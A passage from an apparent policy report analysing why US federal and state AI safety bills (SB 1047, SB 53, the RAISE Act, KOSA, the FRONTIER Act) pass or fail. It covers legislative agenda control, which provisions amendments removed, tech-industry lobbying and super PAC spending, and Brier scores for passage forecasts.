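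AI bills may be meeting the same obstacle. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. That is weak evidence of deliberate blocking, since the House was away for much of August and an election was approaching. Minority members can do little about the schedule. Only the Republican chairs could call a markup of the FRONTIER Act, for example, so Democrat Suhas Subramanyam could only ask for one. In August, he pressed for a September markup and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face hack, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

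The 2025 moratorium fits Cox and McCubbins's theory only partly, because Republican leaders promoted a measure that split their own party. The theory holds that a majority needs unity to change the law but not to preserve it, so it can explain why the moratorium failed but not why leaders tried to pass it. PATA also fits only partly, because it stalled in the Senate, not the House, under a Democratic committee chair in 2023 and 2024 and a Republican one since.

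The theory also fits the states imperfectly. Shor and Kistner found that in Texas, where Republicans have long held both chambers, about 1 in 20 floor votes passed a measure that most Republicans opposed. They found that Democratic majorities generally had more influence over the agenda. A Republican state leader may therefore be less able than the U.S. House Speaker to keep an AI bill off the floor. The theory explains little about bills that a governor blocked, such as SB 1047, because it concerns legislative leaders.

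Tsebelis expects a chamber with scattered opinions to change policy more easily, while Cox and McCubbins expect a divided majority party to rely more on its power to block bills. House Republicans needed at least three attempts to draft a child safety bill they could accept, which favours Cox and McCubbins. But they eventually passed one with Democratic votes, which gives Tsebelis some support.

Control of the floor explains the federal bills' failures better than the filibuster does, so a sponsor in Congress who wins over 60 senators may still face a harder negotiation with the leaders who schedule floor votes. For state AI bills, Krehbiel's deciding player is usually the governor, and a sponsor in Albany or Sacramento would benefit from learning the governor's limits before the final vote.

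### What amendments removed

Opponents often try to weaken a bill rather than kill it. A plausible hypothesis is that the resulting amendments remove liability, duties of care, audits and powers to stop a release, but leave disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in place.

| Duty | Became lasting law | Removed from a bill | Vetoed or pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a release | None | RAISE Act | SB 1047 (vetoed); FRONTIER Act |
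| Company liability for damages | None | PATA | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
| General duty of care | None | KOSA (House version) | SB 1047 (vetoed); KOSA (Senate version) |
| Independent audit | SB 315 | SB 53; RAISE Act | SB 1047 (vetoed); FRONTIER Act |
| Disclosure | AB 587 (in part); SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 | KOSA (researcher access) | SB 1047 (vetoed); PATA; FRONTIER Act |
| Incident reporting | SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 | None | SB 1047 (vetoed); FRONTIER Act |
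| Whistleblower protection | SB 53; Connecticut's SB 5 | FRONTIER Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) |

The record on heavier duties fits the hypothesis well, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Hochul began with SB 53's text, so the losses in California and New York are not independent. Heavier duties also attract more opposition, so it would be surprising if they survived as often as lighter ones.

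The record on the lighter duties is more mixed. Incident reporting survived everywhere, but legislators narrowed it until even the Hugging Face hack fell below California's threshold. SB 53 kept its whistleblower rules but lost the protection for contractors. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reversed the expected pattern by dropping whistleblower protection and keeping both audits and a power to suspend a model. But that bill has not yet reached the late stages at which SB 53 and the RAISE Act lost their strongest provisions.

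Illinois is the main counterexample to the hypothesis, because its legislature kept the audit. The hypothesis may group the duties wrongly, and a duty may be most at risk when it lets an outsider's judgement replace the company's. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have let a court decide that releasing a model was unreasonable, whereas an Illinois auditor cannot overrule a company's decision to release one.

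That explanation fits Illinois partly because it was devised to explain what happened there, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act counts against it. The act requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours even if their own rules allow it, and Congress kept that requirement. A strict rule may survive when it targets a narrow harm that few people defend. A committee markup of the FRONTIER Act would be a better test. Under that bill, licensed assessors would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. If the explanation is right, committee members are likely to weaken the assessors' role before they change the ordinary compliance audit.

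### Telling repair from dilution

The provisions that amendments removed were often flawed, so removing them was not always a loss. KOSA's vague "best interests" duty and AB 587's demand for internal guidelines both had real defects. Lobbying may explain some removals, but a company's objection to a provision can also be correct.

One way to tell whether an amendment repaired a bill or weakened it is to ask whether the duty it removed would have changed any company's conduct. Removing a duty has little effect if no company could have obeyed it or every company already did what it required. For example, SB 1047's shutdown rule excluded downloaded copies, which no developer could have recalled, so that limit repaired the bill.

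If the duty would have changed conduct, the next question is whether the amended bill still addresses the same harm in another way. When KOSA's sponsors removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care, the FTC could still enforce it. That change gave up some enforcement to fix a real problem, so it counts mostly as repair. The House version has no general duty covering features that encourage compulsive use, which makes it a dilution even if House leaders sincerely feared for free speech.

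It also helps to compare how much an amendment changed with how much needed fixing. Hochul complained that the RAISE Act was too vague. Legislators could have addressed this by defining "unreasonable" risk. Deleting the ban went much further than her complaint required.

The test works poorly for rules meant for emergencies. A ban on dangerous releases changes nothing in a year when no company plans one, so it would seem useless if judged only by past behaviour. The test should therefore also cover conduct that is reasonably likely in future. Fines are also hard to judge, because a smaller fine leaves the duty in place. Cutting SB 53's maximum fine matters only if the larger fine would have deterred a company that the smaller one does not. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fell from 2 percent of a year's revenue to 0.2 percent, so some deterrence was probably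 lost.

### Courts after enactment

A bill can still lose provisions in court after it is signed. Tsebelis compares a requirement for court approval to an extra legislative chamber. Hardly any legislators voted against AB 587, but California gave up the law's central reporting rules after X won in the Ninth Circuit.

A court, unlike a legislative chamber, acts only when somebody sues, and it can suspend one part of a law while leaving the rest in force. It may also decline to step in, as a judge did when xAI challenged Minnesota's law on nude deepfakes. Colorado replaced its AI law before any ruling, so a lawsuit may have influenced the outcome without an injunction.

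Courts also influence bills before they pass. Tsebelis describes how French parliamentary majorities after 1981 copied the language of earlier court decisions into their bills to keep the Constitutional Council from striking them down. California's expert group did something similar when it advised keeping required AI disclosures factual and uncontroversial. Such an amendment can repair a bill, because a duty that a court has suspended binds nobody. But legislators who dislike a duty can also use legal risk as an excuse. The AB 587 decision gave them a reason to avoid forcing companies to state opinions on disputed subjects, but a much weaker reason to remove an audit of a company's own safety promises.

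The provisions at legal risk also differ from those at political risk. Governors and legislators removed powers over companies' conduct and mostly left disclosure in place, while X defeated AB 587's disclosure rule by arguing that it compelled speech. A sponsor who replaces a release ban with a published safety framework may satisfy a governor but leave more of the law open to that argument. The frontier laws look safer than AB 587 because they mainly require developers to report what they do. No court is known to have tested the argument against them, and a company facing a fine under the RAISE Act after January would have a strong motive to raise it.

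## Lobbying and election spending by the technology industry

While legislators considered these bills, technology companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on lobbying, advertising and elections. Alix Fraser of Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, argued that this spending explains why KOSA died in the House in 2024, calling the reason "simple: money" (Minkin, 2025, *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration*). The figures are consistent with that claim, but companies could also have spent heavily against a bill that House leaders would have blocked anyway.

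### Federal lobbying since 2024

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every quarter. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* puts the 2025 total for eight large companies at $71 million. The same eight spent about $64 million in 2024, so the total rose by 11 percent. The table gives the figures in millions of dollars. The 2026 figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) and cover one quarter.

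| Company | 2024 | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.4 | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.8 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.4 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | 10.4 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Snap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| X | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Meta spends the most on lobbying, but its 2026 spending is slightly behind its 2025 pace. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, about $900,000 less than a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million in the third quarter.

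AI companies' lobbying spending is growing faster. Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. This figure is not comparable with Issue One's, because it implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.4 million. Companies' own reports already include what they pay outside lobbying firms, so the higher figure may count some of that money twice, but this is a guess.

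Two other counts are meant to isolate lobbying on AI. Outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related federal work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That figure excludes what companies spent on their own staff. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168 percent more than three years earlier. Many of them probably worked for hospitals, banks or defence contractors and had no interest in frontier safety rules.

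### What the reports leave out

Federal lobbying reports don't show how much a company spent against a particular bill. A company must list the issues and bills it lobbied on, but it reports one total for all of them and does not have to disclose which side it took. In 2024 Meta opposed KOSA and supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the $24.4 million it reported covers both bills and all its other federal lobbying.

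The totals also leave out much of what companies spend to influence legislators, including advertising aimed at the public, donations to think tanks, and the pay of advisers whose lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the time they work for a client. Trade associations report their own spending but not what each member asked them to lobby for.

Spending totals also depend on which companies are counted. Issue One's eight do not include Amazon, which spent $4.59 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, according to Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports a federal override of state AI laws, spent $17.96 million in the same quarter, but it lobbies on almost every subject that affects business.

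### Spending in the states

California's records cover more, because the state also requires officials to disclose charitable payments that companies make at the officials' request. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) counted more than $39 million in political spending by AI and cryptocurrency companies in 2025. Meta spent nearly $30 million of that, mostly on contributions to political committees. The total includes a $10,000 charitable payment that Google made at the request of Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53.

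In 2024, when Wiener's SB 1047 was before the California legislature, Google spent $10 million lobbying against AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. In 2025, when the state passed his SB 53, Google's lobbying spending was about $3.5 million. The journalism bill accounts for an unknown part of the difference. Google spent more in the year SB 1047 failed, but that bill was also stricter than SB 53.

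OpenAI and Anthropic spent little on lobbying in Sacramento by comparison. OpenAI reported nearly $140,000 in 2024 and just over $155,000 in 2025. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, reported just over $200,000 in 2025, its first year of reporting there. That was about a seventeenth of Google's spending.

Less is known about New York. In December 2025, while Governor Hochul was negotiating over the RAISE Act, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their lobbying spending in New York on bills like it. That fits the sponsors' complaint about heavy lobbying, but it does not show which of Hochul's changes resulted from the companies' lobbying.

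### The 2022 antitrust bill

The best-documented advertising campaign against a technology bill targeted the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Amy Klobuchar introduced in October 2021. The bill would have banned self-preferencing, in which the largest platforms favour their own products over those of rivals that depend on them. Amazon, for example, could not have ranked its own goods unfairly above those of other sellers. The bill was not modest, because it would have prohibited a profitable business practice.

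Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups spent almost $95 million on lobbying between the start of 2021 and September 2022, according to Fortune (2022). That sum includes lobbying on other issues, and the industry's advertising is easier to connect to the campaign against this bill. The trade group CCIA alone spent more than $23 million on advertising, according to an article on the website of NetChoice, which also ran ads. Next TV's *Sponsors Urge Action on Bipartisan Big Tech Competition Bill* reported that Klobuchar, the bill's sponsor, put the industry's advertising at some $70 million over a year. She had reason to choose a high estimate. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, found that the ads targeted a group of bills, so even an exact total would overstate what the industry spent on hers.

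The bill cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee but never reached the Senate floor, although its supporters insisted they had the votes to pass it. Many people concluded that the advertising had worked. It may well have made the majority leader less willing to schedule a vote that would have put Democrats in close races at risk. But the calendar was also crowded, and nobody tested the supporters' vote count.

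The industry was also divided. Birnbaum (2022) reported in *Google, Apple Rivals to Launch Ad Campaign for Bill Against Big Tech* that a group of smaller companies paid for advertisements supporting the bill in November 2022. They wanted a vote before Republicans took over the House, where leading members had signalled that the bill would fail. Their campaign came late, and the companies they opposed were far richer.

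### Child safety bills

Meta's federal lobbying rose 27 percent in 2024, the year KOSA came closest to becoming law. *Now Is the Time for Congress* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) reports that Meta and Alphabet warned legislators in each party that the bill would lead to censorship of views their party favoured. The centre called Speaker Johnson's resistance a sign that this lobbying was effective.

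That is possible, since Johnson gave much the same reason for holding the bill back. But House Republicans had their own reasons to worry about censorship, and the same companies were lobbying the Senate, which passed KOSA easily in that record year. If spending determined the outcome, it must have swayed a few House leaders but hardly any senators. That could happen, because a company needs to persuade only the people who control the schedule, but annual totals cannot confirm it.

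Issue One reports that during Senate negotiations over KOSA in 2026, Meta tried to add language that would have given the industry immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. With thousands of lawsuits pending, such a clause could have been worth far more to Meta than the bill's defeat.

Child safety bills have also drawn heavy lobbying in California. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for children, because he said its limits were broad enough to amount to a ban. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, blamed social media companies, which she said had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. Daily Journal (2026) could not verify the sum but found that Google's and Meta's spending had jumped in the second half of 2025 and that both had listed the bill in their filings. The legislature still passed the bill,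 so if the lobbyists had any success, it must have been with the governor.

### The AI super PACs of 2026

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and wants light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money is not used on elections, and its chief executive,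 Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an investigation by The Intercept, reported that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, who ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries.

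Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) described the race as crowded. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, even though the side supporting Bores spent almost twice as much on AI. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally. The attack may still have worked as a warning to other legislators, but Bores said the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI."

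After the primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won the seat. Across the whole cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million in 68 House and Senate races. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

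A high overall win rate can hide a weaker record in competitive races. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, advertised wins in 86 of 93 races. White found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White counted the crypto and AI industries together the morning after the vote. Their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

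The election results do not show that the money hurt these candidates. Democrats won both chambers, so a group that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose most of them whatever it spent. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger over data centres, which would have hurt the industry's candidates with or without its advertisements.

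Meta concentrated on state elections. It set aside $65 million for them, according to a New York Times figure repeated in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In California, Meta put $20 million into its own committee, and Meta and Google each put $5 million into another, California Leads. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) calculated in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups in the state's legislative races. Total spending on those races had passed $128 million by late October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022.

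Election money can influence legislators who never face an attack advertisement. Catherine Bracy, whose nonprofit supports AI regulation in California, told CalMatters that members "see that war chest and they worry" about having it used against them. Her explanation is plausible but hard to test, because no vote is recorded when a legislator quietly drops a bill. If the fear depends on legislators believing the industry can win elections, the November election results probably reduced it.

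### Why heavy spending and failure go together

Companies have little reason to spend money on a bill that will die in committee anyway, so they are more likely to fight one that might pass and would cost them a lot.

An invented example shows how this distorts the record. Suppose legislators introduce 1,000 technology bills. Companies ignore 900 of them, each with a 1 percent chance of passing, and lobby against the other 100, cutting each one's chance from 20 percent to 10 percent. About 9 of the ignored bills and 10 of the contested ones become law. Someone comparing pass rates would find that contested bills passed about ten times as often and might conclude that lobbying doesn't work, although it stopped half the contested bills that would otherwise have passed. Someone looking only at the contested bills might blame lobbying for all 90 failures, although 80 of those bills would have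 failed anyway.

Real companies seem to behave like those in the example. ByteDance's record year for federal lobbying was 2024, when Congress passed a law requiring it to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The threat of the law is the most likely reason for the spending, which plainly did not cause the law.

### Research on the effects of lobbying

To avoid studying only famous fights, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew a random sample of 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for four years. On about six in ten issues, policy had not changed by the end. The side with more lobbying money got its way only about half the time. Having allies among senior officials helped much more.

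They explain the weak link between money and policy outcomes partly by the fact that rich and poor groups often work on the same side. They also argue that existing policy already reflects the influence of powerful interests, so those interests often need only to prevent change. Technology law fits this pattern well, since a company that opposes a new disclosure duty is defending the status quo and would usually win in Congress even if it spent nothing. Companies that wanted to override state laws had to change the status quo, and their money did not overcome that disadvantage.

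Lobbying could still have an effect despite the study's findings. If the richer side spends more when it expects to lose, that spending could improve its chances even though it wins only half the time.

Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tried to address this problem using data on all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress and on the energy sector's lobbying. Kang estimated a game-theoretic model in which companies decide how much to spend for or against each policy based on its value to them and what they expect others to do. Because the model treats spending as a response to the stakes, it can separate the effect of lobbying from the reasons for it, provided it describes companies' decisions reasonably well.

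Kang found that lobbying on energy bills had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy became law, yet the average return on the money was over 130 percent. Both can be true because the stakes are so large. If a rule would cost a company $500 million, and $1 million of lobbying makes the rule half a percentage point less likely, the company saves $2.5 million on average. So lobbying can be an excellent investment for a company even when it is a poor explanation for why a given bill died. How well these estimates apply to AI is uncertain, since AI companies are newer to Washington and the public pays more attention.

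Newer research on AI focuses more on how companies exert influence than on how much their influence matters. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* about the ways industry might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These are expert opinions rather than measured effects, but they suggest that spending totals miss an important kind of influence. A company that persuades legislators to consider only voluntary standards may never have to lobby against a mandatory one. Nobody appears to have produced an estimate like Kang's for AI bills.

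### Spending, unity and open support

The cases allow a rough comparison of three possible signs that a bill will pass: low spending against it, a divided industry and open support from a company it would affect.

| Bill | Known spending | Company positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 antitrust bill | Over $23M on ads by CCIA alone | Four largest targets opposed; smaller rivals in favour | Not enacted |
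| KOSA | Unknown; Meta's total lobbying rose 27% in 2024 | Meta and Alphabet opposed; Microsoft, Snap and X in favour | Not enacted |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No known campaign against it | Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and others in favour | Enacted |
| DEFIANCE Act | No known campaign against it | Microsoft and OpenAI in favour | Not enacted |
| SB 1047 | Part of Google's $10M | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed; Anthropic gave qualified approval | Vetoed |
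| SB 53 | Part of Google's $3.5M | Trade groups opposed; Anthropic in favour | Enacted |
| SB 315 | Unknown | Trade groups opposed; OpenAI in favour | Enacted |

Spending is the hardest explanation to judge, because only the antitrust campaign has a spending figure that relates mainly to a few bills. The DEFIANCE Act is still evidence against this explanation, since it stalled without any known campaign to stop it.

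Companies disagreed about KOSA and SB 1047, which failed, and about SB 53 and SB 315, which passed, so division within the industry does not distinguish the bills that passed from those that failed either. Only near-unanimity seems informative. The largest platforms all supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed, and opposed the antitrust bill, which failed, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

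Bills have done best with open support from companies they would regulate, though mainly in the states. Each of the three enacted bills in the table had clear backing from at least one such company, including OpenAI, which endorsed the Illinois bill late. SB 1047 had only Anthropic's cautious approval and Elon Musk's support. In Congress, support helped much less. X and Snap endorsed KOSA, and Facebook said it supported the Honest Ads Act, but neither bill became law. A bill can succeed without a corporate ally, as California's AB 587 did over the objections of business groups.

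A company's support also depends partly on what a bill says. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed fairly light bills, and governors may have signed those bills because they were light. An endorsement is even weaker evidence when the bill barely affects the company. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Fung that Microsoft lost nothing by supporting KOSA because it mainly sells software to companies, while the bill would have made life much harder for rivals such as Google.

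## How well past passage rates predict the fate of AI safety bills

Past passage rates give a probability that a bill will pass, which spending totals and company endorsements do not. If about 4 percent of federal bills become law, the simplest forecast for a new one is a 4 percent chance. One can test such forecasts on bills whose fate is already known by scoring the probability each rate would have given beforehand against what happened.

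### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a probability forecast was from what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = mean of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A 4 percent forecast scores 0.0016 if the bill dies (0.04 squared) and 0.92 if it passes (0.96 squared). Someone who gives every bill a 4 percent chance therefore scores very well on most bills and very badly on the few that become law.

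A low score can also mean little when nearly every bill dies. Nay found that forecasting each federal bill from its chamber's past enactment rate gave an average score of 0.035. Predicting that no bill would ever pass was right 96 percent of the time but did not identify any bills to watch. Nay's best model scored 0.029 with the information available at introduction, 17 percent better than the past rate alone. With each bill's latest text and sponsor list, it scored 0.021, presumably in part because a bill with a revised text has usually already advanced.

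### Testing five reference classes

Passage rates from small samples should be corrected, because a class of bills with no successes so far would otherwise get a forecast of zero. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the forecast after s successes in n cases is (s + 1) / (n + 2). Khan and colleagues found that 3 of 150 federal AI bills had passed, which gives a forecast of 4/152, or 2.6 percent.

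The test covers 11 federal attempts and six state bills from the earlier sections. Each federal attempt either became law or was introduced in a Congress that has ended. They are four versions of the Honest Ads Act, two each of PATA, KOSA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and one of the DEFIANCE Act. The state bills are AB 587, Colorado's SB 25-086, SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

About 27 percent of bills that reach the floor become law, based on figures from Nay and from Eidelman and colleagues. This is the closest substitute for the rate among federal bills that have passed one chamber, for which no ready-made figure exists. Six measures had passed a chamber: KOSA, the DEFIANCE Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024, the TAKE IT DOWN Act again in 2025, the Honest Ads Act as part of the 2019 elections bill, and the moratorium on state AI laws.

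| Reference class | Forecast | Cases | Became law | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal bills | 3.6% | 11 | 1 | 0.086 |
| Federal AI bills | 2.6% | None yet | – | – |
| Federal bills past their first chamber | 27% | 6 | 1 | 0.150 |
| All state bills | 30% | 6 | 4 | 0.357 |
| State bills reintroduced in narrower form | 50%, then 67% | 2 | 2 | 0.181 |

Scores in different rows are not directly comparable because the rows cover different cases. Each score is more useful next to the score of a simple alternative on the same cases.

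**All federal bills.** The base rate scored barely better than a forecast of zero for all 11 attempts, which would have scored 0.091. Almost all of the base rate's score comes from the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. By then the Senate had already passed the bill once and the largest platforms supported it, but the base rate gave it the same chance as PATA.

**Federal AI bills.** This rate cannot be tested fairly yet because its data run to August 2025, after sponsors had introduced all 11 bills. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only enacted law. That act is probably one of the three successes already counted in the rate, so its passage is not a fair test. The first fair test will come on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

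For federal bills that had passed their first chamber, the 27 percent forecast did slightly better than the general rate, which would have scored 0.156 on the same six measures. But the forecast doesn't account for how much time is left in the Congress, which differed greatly between the TAKE IT DOWN Act's two attempts, or for whether leaders in the other chamber want the bill.

The base rate for all state bills predicted outcomes worse than a coin flip, mostly because all six bills tested had already passed both chambers. Adding Connecticut's SB 5 and the seven failed frontier bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah makes 5 successes in 14, or 36 percent. That is close to the forecast, and the score improves to 0.233.

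Before SB 53, this record had no case of a state bill reintroduced in narrower form, so Laplace's rule gives SB 53 a 50 percent chance of passing. After SB 53 became law, the rule gives 67 percent for Connecticut's SB 5, which also passed. But if Connecticut's failed 2025 attempt counts as a narrower version of its 2024 bill, the forecasts fall to 33 percent for SB 53 and 50 percent for SB 5, and the score worsens to 0.347. Because the result depends on how one debatable case is classified, it can't support much of a conclusion.

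### What counts as a case

The 11 federal attempts represent only five proposals, one of which passed, so the passage rate is 9 percent per attempt and 20 percent per proposal. A sponsor who wants to know whether a bill will pass in this Congress needs the rate per attempt, while a company deciding whether to prepare for a rule needs the rate per proposal over several years. Reintroduced bills are also not independent evidence, because the same objection, such as House leaders' dislike of KOSA's duty of care, can defeat each new version.

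Companion bills cause a similar problem within a single Congress. Members often introduce the same text in both chambers, and only one version can become law. In 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act was introduced as both S. 146 and H.R. 633. A count of bills would include one success and one failure, even though the proposal became law.

Passage rates also miss text that becomes law as part of another bill. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015) used text-matching software to trace how material from other bills entered the Affordable Care Act.

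The budget bill that carried the moratorium became law, but only after the Senate had removed the moratorium. Anyone who used the bill's chances of passing to predict the moratorium's fate would have been wrong, even with a perfect estimate of those chances. Conversely, a federal AI safety law could pass as a few pages of a defense act even if every bill named in the previous sections officially dies.

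Small samples also make these rates uncertain. If each bill's outcome were independent of the others, 3 successes in 150 would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 5.7 percent for the true rate. Frontier bills have succeeded in four of the seven states where they have been decided, which gives an interval of 18 to 90 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because states copy one another.

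A bill's estimated chance of passage can depend heavily on which group of bills it is compared with. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* counted 694 state AI bills in 2024, 90 of which (13 percent) had become law. Tech Policy Press' *Tracking California's Proposed AI Legislation* found that 20 of 30 California AI bills (67 percent) had passed both houses that year. SB 1047 belongs to both groups, so a supporter could have quoted 67 percent and an opponent 13 percent, although the higher figure leaves out the governor's decision.

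### What forecasters expected

Several websites publish forecasts that use more than a passage rate. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts for real money. A contract that pays $1 if a bill becomes law and costs 23 cents implies a probability of about 23 percent. Manifold works similarly but mainly uses play money, while Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates without trading.

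SB 1047 is the most informative case. While the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision, the forum discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* began from the observation that California's governor vetoes about 15 percent of bills. Traders nevertheless put the chance of a veto near 50 percent. Neel Nanda, one of the traders betting against the bill, estimated it at 80 percent. He argued that the usual rate was a poor guide to a bill that Nancy Pelosi had publicly denounced. Another trader estimated 60 percent, citing the unusual number of Democrats who had voted no or not voted.

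The more divided votes in August were a late sign of trouble. According to Bustamante, the Senate had first passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May 2024. By 20 September, the Manifold market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* showed a 77 percent chance of a veto, a 17 percent chance of a signature, and a 6 percent chance of the bill becoming law without one.

| Forecast that SB 1047 would become law | Probability | Brier score |
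|---|---|---|
| California's usual veto rate | 85% | 0.72 |
| Traders early in the governor's review | About 50% | 0.25 |
| All state bills | 30% | 0.09 |
| Manifold on 20 September 2024 | 23% | 0.05 |
| Nanda | 20% | 0.04 |

The 30 percent rate did well here by accident. It describes bills at introduction, most of which never reach a governor, and SB 1047 had already passed both chambers. The veto rate seemed to be the better match, but it predicted the outcome far less accurately because most bills that reach Newsom do not divide his party or the technology industry. The traders who studied those differences made the better forecast. This is only one case, though, and someone who always predicted vetoes would also have been right.

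Forecasters underestimated the chance that states would pass AI safety laws the following year. In June 2025, Manifold put the chance of a California AI safety law that year at 47 percent and of one in New York at 24 percent. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* resolved yes in October, so the June forecast scores 0.28. The New York forecast scores 0.58 if the RAISE Act counts. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, did much better. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he said he had "roughly 75% confidence" that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September, which scores 0.06.

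The available forecasts on the moratorium are much less useful. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) shows a probability of 0.1 percent, and Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) shows 3 percent. Both figures would score almost perfectly, but they date from after the Senate had removed the clause, so they are not evidence that forecasters foresaw the outcome.

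When a bill is weakened, a forecaster can predict the vote correctly and still lose a bet on it. After Cruz replaced the ban with a funding condition, traders in another moratorium market, Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025), asked whether a weaker version would count as a moratorium. The person running the market decided that a penalty of up to $500 million per state would not, but that $40 billion might.

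KOSA's prediction market has a similar problem. On 7 April 2026, Kalshi traders gave the bill a 21 percent chance of becoming law before 2027, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the Kids Online Safety Act become law?*. Octagon AI recorded the last trade at 15 percent by early June. But under the contract terms on Coinbase, a law that merely requires some platforms to provide safeguards for minors would also count. The House's KIDS Act would probably qualify, so the price overstated the chance of a law with KOSA's duty of care.

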